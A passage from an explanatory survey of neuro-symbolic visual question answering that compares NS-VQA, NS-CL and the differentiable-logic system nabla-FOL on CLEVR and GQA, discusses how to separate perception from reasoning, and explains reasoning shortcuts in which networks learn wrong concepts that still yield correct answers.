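Here $P_{ji}(r)$ is the probability that object $i$ stands in relation $r$ to object $j$. Suppose the red mug scores 0.95 for "mug", 0.98 for "red" and 0.96 for being left of the laptop, and the other objects score low. The `filter` step returns 0.95 for the mug, and the `and` and `exist` steps also return 0.95. This final number is the score for "mug", so training on the correct answer "yes" raises that score and leaves the scores for "red" and "left" unchanged.

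The formulas have nothing to learn, so training adjusts only the perception module and the question parser. As in PG+EE, the two parts are hard to train together, because each can learn only if the other is roughly right. Mao and colleagues dealt with this through a curriculum:

1. The model learns colours, shapes and other object concepts from short questions, such as "What is the shape of the red object?"
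2. It learns relations from slightly longer questions, while the object concepts stay fixed.
3. It trains on all CLEVR questions, at first with the whole perception module fixed and then with everything adjustable.

The scenes also grow from three objects to ten. When Mao and colleagues dropped this gradual increase, perception stayed at about the level of random guessing. Without the ordering by question length, joint training did not converge.

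In the last stage, while perception is fixed, the model can try every possible program for a question and keep those that give the right answer. Some do so by accident, since the same red object may be to the left of both the sphere and the cube. The training loss therefore weights each program by the probability the parser already gives it. An accidental program fails on other images, so its weight gradually falls.

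NS-CL reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR with 5,000 training images. MAC reached 67.3% and TbD 54.2% when trained on a tenth of CLEVR's images. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to NS-CL's fixed operations, since the other models also have to learn how to count and compare. NS-CL classified the attributes of individual objects with about 99% accuracy, which is more direct evidence about its concepts than its accuracy on questions.

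One of its failures shows how a reader can trace an error. The question was about a box to the left of a blue metal cylinder, and the program stopped because it found no such cylinder. The stored description had the cylinder's colour, shape and size right but listed its material as rubber.

### What fixes the meaning of a symbol

| Source of training | NS-VQA | NS-CL |
|---|---|---|
| object locations | outlines in 4,000 rendered images | boxes in 4,000 rendered images |
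| attributes | labels for every object | none |
| programs | 270 | none |
| vocabulary | fixed list of attribute values | known list of concept words and their types |
| answers | used to improve the parser | used for both concepts and parser |

*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) describes NS-CL as needing no annotations on images. This is true of attributes, but its detector was trained on annotated bounding boxes. Its supervision still differs greatly from that of NS-VQA, where labels determine what "red" means and training penalises the image network whenever it assigns the wrong colour. NS-CL learns the meaning of "red" from the answers to questions.

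For colours and shapes this works well on CLEVR, because those words are themselves answers. Swapping the vectors for "red" and "blue" would make the model call red mugs blue and lose accuracy. But "left" is never an answer in CLEVR, so NS-CL has to infer that concept from its effect on other answers, and it classified relations less accurately. CLEVR also always follows a relation with a filter, which made relations harder to learn, so Mao and colleagues had to add a question type, "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?"

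Answers are also less informative about rare concepts. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested both models on rendered scenes of vehicles. When all concepts were equally common in training, NS-VQA scored 90.3% and NS-CL 86.1% on a test set dominated by certain shapes, colours and materials. When those concepts were rare in training, the scores fell to 75.3% and 60.6%.

Labels don't guarantee that a network will separate shape from colour either, as NS-VQA's confusion of the two showed. They specify which training objects are cubes, but not which visual features the network should use to recognise one. Mao and colleagues found that NS-CL made the same mistake when it learned its concepts directly from the restricted colours. With attribute functions they had already trained and frozen, it scored 98.9% on the swapped colours. If that earlier training included cubes of every colour,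 the functions already separated shape from colour, and the result is little evidence of whether answers alone could have taught them to.

### What the table leaves out

An NS-VQA table takes up less than 100 bytes per image, while the features that PG+EE uses take up at least 20,000. Most of what is in the picture is therefore lost before the program starts. The table has no answer to questions about anything outside CLEVR's small vocabulary, such as whether a mug is chipped.

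The table also leaves out the image network's uncertainty. If the network gives a mug a 51% chance of being red and a 49% chance of being orange, the table lists only "red". Li and colleagues built a version of NS-VQA that keeps the probabilities and looks for the most likely result over the whole program. Accuracy on their standard vehicle scenes rose from 92.8% to 95.8%. When the model was trained on plain vehicles and tested on vehicles with textures and differently coloured parts, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.8%. That is still far below the 96.8% it scored on plain vehicles, because keeping the probabilities cannot make up for an image network that fails to recognise the objects.

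Yi and colleagues also tried their image networks on photographs of paper boxes and rolls that resembled CLEVR objects. The networks described most of them correctly but sometimes mistook shadows for objects.

### Real photographs

Yang, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning*, retrained NS-VQA on GQA, with 1,703 kinds of object, 618 attributes and 311 relations. It scored 28.8% on the test set, where the other models they listed scored between 49.7% and 63.2%. Results on the validation set show where the problem lay:

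| Scene description | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| most likely labels only, as in NS-VQA | 40.5% |
| probabilities kept | 43.9% |
| probabilities kept, with training on the correct result of each step | 58.5% |
| human-annotated scene graphs | 95.3% |

The programs almost always gave the right answer when the scene description was correct. Kochiev's rebuilt neural state machine scored only 67.2% on GQA with annotated graphs, so hand-written operations seem to make much better use of a good description. When Yang and colleagues replaced the object features with random ones, NS-VQA's accuracy fell to 7.0%, while three other models still scored between 33% and 38%. The drop is a good sign for interpretability because it means that NS-VQA's answers depend on the scene description.

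NS-CL does better than NS-VQA on photographs, perhaps because it keeps feature vectors instead of words. Li and colleagues report that a version of NS-CL scored 56.1% on GQA, against 39.6% for NS-VQA. But a readable trace can still be wrong. In an example from Mao and colleagues' tests on photographs, NS-CL selected a dish instead of the cake and still gave the right answer.

More recent systems replace the specially trained detector with large pretrained models. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) criticises an earlier program-based method for depending on detectors built for one domain. It runs its programs directly on natural images using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a vision-language model names the objects and an exact symbolic program computes the result. *NePTune* (2025) keeps the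 model's uncertainty and combines it using soft logic, but its results still depend on how well the underlying models recognise things.

*Declarative Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Eiter, Hadl and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for GQA that needs no training. It describes only the parts of the scene that the question mentions. For the mug question, it would look for mugs and laptops, estimate their colours and check which objects are to the left of others. This makes it less dependent on a fixed vocabulary, although GQA supplied the programs. The system scored 39.5%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, a vision-language model that answers directly. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch, 2026) reports that the system's logical rules, which language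 models can help extend, always give the right answer if the scene description and the program are correct, so the errors again come from those inputs rather than from the reasoning.

*WINE* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the table contain gaps, so an entry for colour or material can hold several possible values. The program keeps track of which objects must belong to a set and which only might. If the red mug's colour entry is "red or orange", filter[red] returns the mug as a possible member, and exist cannot yet return "yes" or "no". A small vision-language model fills in entries one at a time. The system answers once all remaining possibilities give the same answer, and otherwise passes the question to a model with 8 billion parameters.

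On CLEVR, this caution made the answers more reliable. With the same attribute predictions, 2.4% of the answers from NS-VQA's original executor were wrong, compared with 0.5% for WINE, which left slightly more questions unanswered. On GQA, WINE scored 78.3%, while the large model alone scored 76.5%. However, WINE was given the objects, boxes, relations and programs, and the questions it supports make up only 15% of GQA's balanced validation set. Most of its advantage came from questions that could be answered from this supplied information, before WINE checked any colours or materials.

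Kim and colleagues then removed some of this help in tests on a separate set of 26,018 questions, on which the large model alone made 6,120 errors. WINE made 5,497 errors with everything supplied, 6,219 when simple rules worked out the relations from the boxes, and 7,888 when a small model also wrote the programs. In that last version, 70% of the answers WINE gave without checking any colour or material were wrong, even though the program had left only one possible answer.

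## Separating perception from reasoning with differentiable logic

When NS-VQA answers wrongly, a reader can check whether the error came from the table or the program. This isn't possible with MAC, because it uses the same learned vectors to recognise things and to reason about them. In 2020, Amizadeh and colleagues built a system called ∇-FOL (∇ is the symbol for a gradient, and FOL stands for first-order logic) to measure these two abilities separately on photographs. It translates a question into a logical formula, uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each basic fact in the formula, and combines these probabilities into an answer by fixed arithmetic.

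### How entangled the earlier models are

Amizadeh and colleagues object to operators that work on latent features, which are learned vectors whose numbers have no fixed meaning. They object partly because such operators are hard to interpret. If filter[red] receives these vectors and returns a map, only its name suggests what it did with them. They also object that such operators make reasoning hard to measure. A model's score on GQA can rise because its detector has become better at spotting cups, and nobody could distinguish this from an improvement in following relations.

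They sort the earlier models by how far reasoning is separate from perception:

| Model | What the steps work on | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| NMN, MAC | learned image features | entangled |
| neural state machine, XNM | learned features of objects | partly entangled |
| NS-VQA | a table of labels | fully disentangled |
| NS-CL | probabilities of concepts | fully disentangled |
| ∇-FOL | probabilities of facts | fully disentangled |

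XNM is a 2019 module network that works on scene graphs. The first row is less definite than the others because Amizadeh and colleagues call NMN and MAC entangled without saying to what degree. The boundary between partial and full separation depends on what the operators receive. NS-CL also stores a learned vector for each object, but its filter step receives only probabilities computed from that vector. The neural state machine's steps multiply vectors directly by learned matrices, although those vectors are built from labelled components.

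Amizadeh and colleagues criticize NS-VQA and NS-CL because their operations are heuristics made for the question language of one dataset. NS-CL, for example, takes a minimum in its filter operation but a sum in its relate operation. A system used for measurement needs sounder arithmetic, since otherwise the operations themselves could cause a wrong answer.

### From a question to a formula

In first-order logic, the mug question becomes

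$$\exists X\, \exists Y:\ \text{Mug}(X) \wedge \text{Red}(X) \wedge \text{Left}(X, Y) \wedge \text{Laptop}(Y)$$

which states that there are objects X and Y such that X is a red mug, Y is a laptop, and X is to the left of Y. Mug, Red and Laptop are predicates of one object, and Left is a predicate of two.

Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, finds the objects and supplies a feature vector for each. A "visual oracle" then estimates the probability that a predicate holds of an object or a pair of objects. The oracle is an ordinary network with three hidden layers, and its estimates can be wrong.

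∇-FOL defines the attention on object $x_i$ as the probability that a formula $F$ is true when its variable X stands for that object:

$$\alpha(F \mid x_i) = \Pr(F \text{ is true when } X = x_i)$$

If the map for "laptop" gives object 3 a weight of 0.9, the system estimates a 90% probability that object 3 is a laptop. Researchers can check such estimates against labelled images. MAC's softmax weights have no comparable meaning. However, the definition only specifies what the weight should represent, and the trained oracle's "laptop" score may not correspond to actual laptops.

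Three operators turn one attention map $a$ into another. Here $P_i(\pi)$ is the oracle's probability that predicate $\pi$ holds of object $i$, and $P_{ij}(\pi)$ is its probability that $\pi$ holds between objects $i$ and $j$.

| Operator | Output for object $i$ |
|---|---|
| Neg | $1 - a_i$ |
| Filter[π] | $P_i(\pi)\, a_i$ |
| Relate[π] | $1 - \prod_j \big(1 - P_{ij}(\pi)\, a_j\big)$ |

At the end, a quantifier reduces the map to a single probability:

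$$\text{exists: } 1 - \prod_i (1 - a_i) \qquad \text{for all: } \prod_i a_i \qquad \text{none: } \prod_i (1 - a_i)$$

The Relate formula in the table applies to "there is a Y". If the question concerns all Y, Relate multiplies the terms $P_{ij}(\pi)\, a_j$ instead.

These formulas are differentiable and have no learnable parameters, so training on answers adjusts only the oracle. For a yes-or-no question, the system compares the final probability with a threshold. It treats an open question as a series of yes-or-no questions. For "What colour is the mug?" it computes the probability that there is a red mug, a blue mug and so on, and picks the colour with the highest probability. A compiler expresses GQA's operations in terms of these few parts. For instance, it translates a check that a mug and a laptop have the same colour into a check that some colour applies to both. The translation covers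 98% of GQA's questions.

### The mug question in probabilities

Suppose the oracle returns these invented values for the desk:

| Object | Mug | Red | Laptop | Left of object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red mug) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 (blue mug) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 (laptop) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The calculation starts from the laptop and works outwards:

| Step | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
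|---|---|---|---|
| Filter[laptop] | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Relate[left] | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Filter[red] | 0.648 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Filter[mug] | 0.583 | 0.043 | 0 |

The 0.72 is 0.8 × 0.9, the probability that object 1 is to the left of a laptop. The final step gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.583)(1 - 0.043) = 0.601$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the answer is "yes".

This is slightly too high. In their proofs, Amizadeh and colleagues assume that the basic facts are independent, so that object 1 being red has no bearing on object 3 being a laptop. They also assume that the completed statements about different objects are independent, which does not follow. "Object 1 is a red mug to the left of a laptop" and the same statement about object 2 both depend on object 3 being a laptop, and if it isn't one, both are false together. Counting the laptop only once gives the exact probability under the first assumption:

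$$0.9 \times \big[1 - (1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.8)(1 - 0.8 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.3)\big] = 0.598$$

An error of 0.003 is harmless, but the error grows when the shared object's identity is uncertain. Suppose two objects are certainly red mugs to the left of object 3, and object 3 has a 40% chance of being a laptop. The exact probability is 0.4, while the recursion gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 and changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

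Research on databases with uncertain entries uses the same recursion. *Approximate Lifted Inference with Probabilistic Databases* (Gatterbauer and Suciu, 2014) shows that for queries of this kind, which contain no negation, treating a shared event as several independent ones can raise the result but never lower it. The result also depends on the order of the variables. Starting from the mugs and ending with the laptop gives 0.598, because the calculation then uses the laptop's probability only once. With several possible mugs and several possible laptops, neither order is exact in general, so Gatterbauer and Suciu compute more than one order and keep the lowest result.

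No exact method is likely to be fast for every query. The mug question has the form "there are x and y such that R(x), S(x, y) and T(y)", which *Lower Bounds for Exact Model Counting and Applications in Probabilistic Databases* (2013) uses as its example of a hard query. Computing its probability is #P-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Without the condition that y is a laptop, the query would be easy. *A Unifying Algorithm for Hierarchical Queries* (2025) restates the result that every query of this type is either solvable in polynomial time or #P-complete. ∇-FOL always runs in polynomial time, so it has to approximate in the hard cases.

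*What's Left?* (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2023), a later logic-based system, avoids the double counting in another way, using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "exists". On the mug question these rules give 0.8, the lowest of the four probabilities for object 1. They also stop small errors from adding up. If 36 boxes each have a 2% chance of being a red mug, the product rule gives a 52% chance that there is one, while the maximum gives 2%. But 0.8 is the probability of the least likely condition, so it overstates the chance that all four hold.

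### Easy and hard questions

Amizadeh and colleagues first ran ∇-FOL with perfect perception, taking every probability from GQA's human-annotated scene graphs and using GQA's own programs. It answered 96% of the validation questions correctly, and almost all of the remaining errors they inspected came from mistakes in the annotations. This is higher than the human score, but the comparison is little evidence of reasoning ability because software generated GQA's questions and answers from the same scene graphs. The result shows that the logic is implemented correctly and that, with perfect perception, GQA requires little beyond that logic.

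They then trained the oracle on answers alone, using features from Faster R-CNN, and kept the correct programs. Accuracy on GQA's balanced Test-Dev set was 51.86%. It was 42.73% on open questions and 65.08% on binary ones, which have a yes-or-no answer or offer two alternatives.

Amizadeh and colleagues call this the base model and use it to sort the test questions. If it answers a question correctly, they count the question as easy and credit the answer to perception alone. If it fails, they infer that the visual features do not contain enough information for plain logic, and count the question as hard. Another model's reasoning score is its accuracy on the hard questions, which measures how well it compensates for imperfect perception. Its error rate on the easy questions measures how often it fails where logic would have been enough. The tested model can have any design as long as it receives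 the same visual features.

Their example of a model compensating for missing visual information is the question "What is behind the broken wooden chair?" The features may not show whether the chair is broken, but if the picture has only one chair, a model can ignore the adjective and still look behind the right object.

They tested MAC and LXMERT. LXMERT has one encoder for the words, one for the 36 detected objects, and a third that connects them (Tan and Bansal, 2019). Each layer of the third encoder updates every word's representation with information from the objects, and every object's representation with information from the words. Before training on a particular dataset, LXMERT is trained on 9.18 million pairs of images and sentences to fill in hidden words, predict the features and labels of hidden objects, decide whether a sentence matches an image, and answer questions.

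| Model | Questions | All | Hard | Error on easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | open | 41.66% | 18.12% | 26.70% |
| MAC | binary | 71.70% | 58.77% | 21.36% |
| MAC | all | 55.37% | 30.54% | 23.70% |
| LXMERT | open | 47.02% | 25.27% | 22.92% |
| LXMERT | binary | 77.63% | 63.02% | 13.93% |
| LXMERT | all | 61.07% | 38.43% | 17.87% |

Amizadeh and colleagues conclude that LXMERT reasons considerably better than MAC when the visual evidence is vague, and attribute the difference to LXMERT's pretraining. Both models fail on many questions that the base model answers correctly, including about a quarter of the easy open ones.

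### Calibration by the context of the question

∇-FOL itself cannot compensate for poor perception in this way. Its oracle scores "laptop" without using the rest of the question, and one low score can make the whole formula's score low. Amizadeh and colleagues therefore added a step that adjusts the attention after each operator.

The adjustment comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that over many images, the attention values follow one beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) when the formula is true and another when it is false. If $C$ is the probability that the formula is true, given an attention value α, then the odds that it is true are

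$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{\alpha^a}{d\,(1-\alpha)^b}$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the formula is true before considering the image, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ depend on the shapes of the two distributions. If $a$, $b$ and $d$ are 1 and $c$ is 0.5, then $C$ equals α. Raising $c$ to 0.8 increases a laptop score of 0.3 to 0.63, but a score of 0.01 to only 0.04. An LSTM takes the program's predicates as input and sets the four parameters for each step. Amizadeh and colleagues train the calibrator on answers while keeping the oracle frozen.

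The table shows the effect when a trained parser, instead of GQA, supplies the programs:

| Measure | ∇-FOL | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy, all questions | 51.45% | 54.76% |
| accuracy, binary | 64.65% | 71.99% |
| accuracy, open | 41.22% | 41.22% |
| accuracy, hard | 1.81% | 12.91% |
| error on easy | 2.39% | 6.32% |
| consistency | 87.22% | 84.48% |

The whole gain from calibration comes from binary questions. Accuracy on open questions is unchanged to the hundredth of a point, both overall and on the hard and easy subsets. On binary questions, calibration corrected roughly five answers for every two it made wrong. Amizadeh and colleagues acknowledge these new errors and describe them as a danger for any model that departs from strict logic to gain accuracy.

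Some of what the calibrator learns keeps perception and reasoning separate. If the oracle always scores lamps too low, raising the scores for "lamp" corrects that error. Long formulas also need some correction, since the product of five probabilities of 0.85 is only 0.44. But the LSTM receives no image, so it can also learn which combinations of words usually describe something real and favour "yes" for those. Amizadeh and colleagues point out that the calibrator modulates the visual scores without replacing them, but how much it changes them depends on the learned parameters. With $c$ at 0.99 and the others at 1, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.92.

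Calibration also weakens the meaning of individual steps. The LSTM processes the whole program in both directions, so the score for "laptop" can depend on whether the question later mentions a mug. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar dependence in their module networks. ∇-FOL makes it easier to detect, because the oracle's original probabilities remain available and a reader can compare each score before and after calibration.

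*Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2021) made a similar trade with NS-CL. An LSTM weights each step of a program, so that a strong match for "bag" no longer outweighs the condition "not black". Each concept vector can also have its own length, which raises the scores of some concepts over others. Accuracy on GQA rose from 47.0% to 56.1%. The vectors of common concepts grew longest, so this model too had learned what is usually in a picture and stored that knowledge in the concepts.

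### Does the hard-set score measure reasoning?

Binary questions inflate the overall scores on the hard set. The base model got every hard question wrong, so the right answer to a hard binary question is always the one it didn't choose. Random guessing would score 50% on these questions, compared with 58.77% for MAC, 63.02% for LXMERT and 37.82% for calibrated ∇-FOL. Guessing would therefore beat ∇-FOL without any reasoning, so a higher score on these questions doesn't necessarily indicate better reasoning. About a third of the hard questions seem to be binary, but they account for more than half of the hard questions that MAC and LXMERT answer correctly.

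Knowledge of common answers could explain much of the rest. Hudson and Manning trained an LSTM on the questions alone, and it correctly answered 22.69% of GQA's open questions and 61.90% of its binary ones. At those rates, it would score about 36% on the hard questions, between MAC and LXMERT. It would probably do somewhat worse, because the base model may also have learned the common answers, which would have removed those questions from the hard set. Amizadeh and colleagues did not run this control.

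They offer consistency as evidence that the hard set is meaningful. Hudson and Manning designed this measure to check whether a model that answers one question correctly also correctly answers others whose answers follow from it. For example, a model that answers that an apple is to the left of a plate should also answer that the plate is to the right of the apple. On the hard set, MAC's consistency was 71.04% and LXMERT's was 81.05%. The LSTM without images had a consistency of 68.68% on GQA as a whole, so MAC's figure is weak evidence that it was doing more than guessing, while LXMERT's is considerably better evidence.

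LXMERT's lead over MAC does not show that its design is better at reasoning either. In Tan and Bansal's tests, LXMERT scored 60.0% on GQA with pretraining, but without it scored 50.0%, which is below MAC's score. The pretraining included GQA's training questions and millions of captions for photographs from Visual Genome, the collection on which GQA is based. This could have taught LXMERT to recognise more in the same features, follow relations better or guess better, and any of these would raise its hard-set score.

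The split also depends heavily on the oracle. A wrong answer from the base model may mean that the features lack the necessary information, as Amizadeh and colleagues assume, or that an oracle trained only on answers never learned to extract it. The second explanation is plausible, since Yang and colleagues' version of NS-VQA did much better on GQA when they also trained it on the correct result of each step. Li and colleagues' symbolic model, which has its own detector, answered 37.42% of the hard questions correctly, about as many as LXMERT. The comparison is not strict because the model uses different features, but many of the questions are evidently hard only for one combination of detector and oracle.

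On the easy set, the base model scores 65.08% on binary questions, only three points above the LSTM that never saw an image, so a correct answer there is poor evidence that the answer came from perception. On open questions it leads by 20 points, which makes a correct answer much stronger evidence.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Amizadeh and colleagues explicitly include the use of language priors and real-world biases. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) calls this "educated guesses" and proposes a measure that penalises it. The measure groups GQA's questions by type and subject, such as the colour of roses, and scores a model on the answers that are rare within each group. To test it, Kervadec and colleagues trained one model on GQA's balanced questions and another on the full, more biased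 set. The models' total accuracy differed by only 1.4% in relative terms, but their accuracy on the rarest answers differed by 25.7%. The hard-set score has not been tested in this way.

*How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (Kervadec, Jaunet et al., 2021) argues that if the detector misses an object that a question depends on, even a perfect model can answer correctly only by a statistical shortcut. This matters for the hard set, where one question asks whether a boy's hair is short and white although the hair is not visible in the picture, so a correct answer is a guess. If the hard questions do lack the necessary visual information, success on them largely measures guessing; otherwise, it partly measures better perception.

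The broken chair best illustrates a third possibility, that the model ignores "broken" but still finds the chair and looks behind it. GQA contains many questions of this kind. When Li and colleagues deleted every filter and relate step that a program could do without, which changed 59% of the questions, their model's accuracy fell by only 2.6 points overall and 4.7 points on the hard set. Ignoring an uncertain adjective is therefore often a sensible strategy, but it makes the steps harder to interpret, because a filter whose removal leaves the answer unchanged does not help explain that answer.

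Even the boundary between perception and reasoning can be disputed. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020) counts spatial relations as perception and uses "reasoning" only for questions that also need logic or prior knowledge, such as whether a food is healthy. By that definition, much of the mug question is perception.

Better perception may change how a model reaches its answers. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues trained a small Transformer on GQA's annotated objects instead of detected ones. Compared with a similar model that used an ordinary detector, its accuracy depended far less on whether the correct answer was common. They infer that noisy vision during training makes models more likely to learn shortcuts, although they concede they have no formal proof that their model reasons.

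Researchers now apply the comparison with perfect perception to vision-language models. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-4B the correct boxes and enlarged crops for questions about small details in photographs. When the model no longer had to find the evidence, its accuracy rose from 81.7% to 90.6%, and about half of its errors disappeared. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same problem when it receives the image, a text description of the image, or no visual evidence. Both methods change the model's input instead of sorting questions by another model's mistakes.

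*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) has the model write down what it sees before it reasons. It then compares this description with a correct one and checks the reasoning against a description instead of the image. If a model described a red mug as orange and concluded that there was no red mug to the left of the laptop, this check could mark the perception as wrong and the reasoning as right. The method requires tasks where text can capture everything relevant in the picture, which is much harder to satisfy for photographs than for CLEVR's cubes and spheres.

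## Correct answers from wrongly learned concepts

∇-FOL and the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner calculate their answers with fixed formulas, so no step can do another step's work, the way the find module did in the collapsed module networks. But the perception network still has to learn what "red" and "laptop" mean from training on answers, which may not be enough to determine those meanings. A model that reaches the best possible training score with a correct program but wrong concepts has learned a reasoning shortcut.

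### Two mugs with swapped colours

Suppose every training image shows two mugs, each red or blue, and the only question is "Are the mugs the same colour?" A network names the colour of each mug, and a fixed program compares the names. Here is what happens if the network has learned the two colours the wrong way round:

| True colours | Colours the network reports | Program's answer | Correct answer |
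|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | blue, blue | yes | yes |
| red, blue | blue, red | no | no |
| blue, red | red, blue | no | no |
| blue, blue | red, red | yes | yes |

The swapped network has the same training loss as a correct one, and more data of the same kind would not change that. The answers do rule out some other mistakes. For example, a network that labels every mug red would always answer "yes" and fail on the mixed pairs.

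A single question that names a colour can expose the swap. "Is the left mug red?" exposes it on any image, but "Is there a red mug?" does so only when both mugs are the same colour. If the colours differ, the swapped network still finds one mug that it calls red and correctly answers yes.

There are more shortcuts if the network looks at both mugs together. For example, it could report "red, red" for every matching pair and "red, blue" for every mixed pair. For each of the two matching pairs, the network can report either matching pair, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities, and the same holds for the mixed pairs. That makes 16 ways to answer everything correctly, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues get the same count for a task with two binary digits. If the network instead applies the same function to each mug separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap the two colours.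 This is a good reason to classify objects one at a time, provided that one object's features contain no information about the other.

### The formal definition

Let $g$ be the true concepts in an image, for example (red, blue), and let $x$ be the image itself. The perception network $f$ turns $x$ into a probability distribution over possible combinations of concepts. Marconato and colleagues average this output over all images with the same true concepts:

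$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(x \mid g)}\,[f(x)]$$

Here $p^*(x \mid g)$ is the distribution of images that contain $g$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The function α therefore describes what the network reports when the truth is $g$. Let β be the model's fixed program, which turns concepts into an answer, and let β* be the rule that produced the correct answers in the data. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if the network is able to learn some $f$ that produces it, and if

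$$\alpha \neq \text{id} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \;\text{ for every } g \in \text{supp}(G)$$

The identity function, id, maps every concept to itself. $G$ stands for the true concepts as they vary across the data, and supp(G) is the set of combinations that occur in training. In the mug example, α(red, blue) is (blue, red), so α differs from the identity but leads to the same answer. A VQA model runs a different program for each question, so a shortcut has to give the right answer to every training question.

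The first condition applies to every possible combination of concepts, but the second applies only to combinations that occur in training. A "red" test that actually detects glossiness is therefore a shortcut even if it identifies every colour in the training images correctly, because it would misclassify a matt red mug.

Suppose each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines one answer. If no shortcut maps every combination to a single other one, then any model with the best possible score on unlimited data has learned the right concepts. This result also depends on the model being unable to give an answer full confidence while dividing its confidence between concepts that lead to different answers. Exact probabilistic logic meets this requirement, but some forms of fuzzy logic may not.

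### Sums of handwritten digits

In the standard example in this literature, a network reads two handwritten digits and a program adds them. The network is trained only on the sum. Suppose the two training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten readings of the first pair and six of the second give the right sum, so only one of the 60 combined readings that fit the data is correct.

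Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, remove all the shortcuts. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the correct readings of 4, 3 and then 2 follow. The shortcuts arose here because the training examples weren't varied enough. In the mug example, the training data already included every combination of colours, and the problem came from a question that treats red and blue alike.

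The model's answers stay correct on familiar data, so the wrongly learned concepts become apparent when someone inspects them or uses them for another task. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving model that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. It can report every pedestrian as a red light and still stop each time, but its explanation will be false. If someone then gives the same network a new rule that lets an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive towards pedestrians because it treats them as red lights.

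### Shortcuts as symmetries

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) assume, in effect, that the network has already sorted its inputs into groups, and ask which concept each group stands for. A mapping φ assigns a concept to each group, and the task's rules limit which mappings are allowed. More than one mapping may satisfy all the rules, and any that differs from the intended one is a shortcut.

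In their opening example, four groups $n_0$ to $n_3$ should stand for the numbers 0 to 3, and there are two rules:

$$\varphi(n_0) + \varphi(n_3) = 3 \qquad \varphi(n_1) + \varphi(n_2) = 3$$

Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both, because one can reverse either pair and swap the two pairs (2 × 2 × 2). If someone reveals that $n_1$ is 1, two mappings remain. Revealing that $n_0$ is 0 then leaves only the intended one.

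These alternatives exist because the rules have symmetries, which are ways of rearranging the concepts without breaking any rule. The swap of red and blue is the simplest kind. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task is free of shortcuts only if no two concepts can be swapped in this way, but that ruling out such swaps is not enough. Their counterexample has three groups, each of which must be one more than the group before, with 0 following 2. The mappings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy this rule, although no swap of two numbers turns one into another. Checking only whether pairs of concepts can be swapped would therefore miss these shortcuts.

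Takemura and colleagues look for shortcuts of any kind by writing the rules in a logic programming language and having a solver search for alternative mappings. They ran this method on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024 for studying reasoning shortcuts. The search stopped at 10,000 mappings and took about half a second at most.

| Task | Type | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
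|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | digits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | digits | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | digits | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | digits | 4 | 0 |
| Kandinsky | visual logic | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | visual logic | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | driving | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | driving | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Counting shortcuts could take much longer for larger tasks because it is #P-complete, like the hard probability queries that ∇-FOL has to approximate. Rsbench includes a tool, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts by counting the solutions of a logical formula. The tool assumes that the network processes each object separately.

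The method of Takemura and colleagues requires explicit rules and an analyst who knows the intended mapping. Their proofs mostly consider one-to-one mappings, which leaves out networks that merge several concepts into one. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of merging, in which the only rule is that the first two digits add up to the third, so a network can read every digit as 0. The counts for the visual-logic and driving tasks also come from rules based on only two to eight artificial examples, and a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. Most importantly, the counts cover the shortcuts that the rules allow, not those that a trained network has learned, so a network might still learn the right concepts on a task with thousands of possible shortcuts.

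### Labels and prototypes

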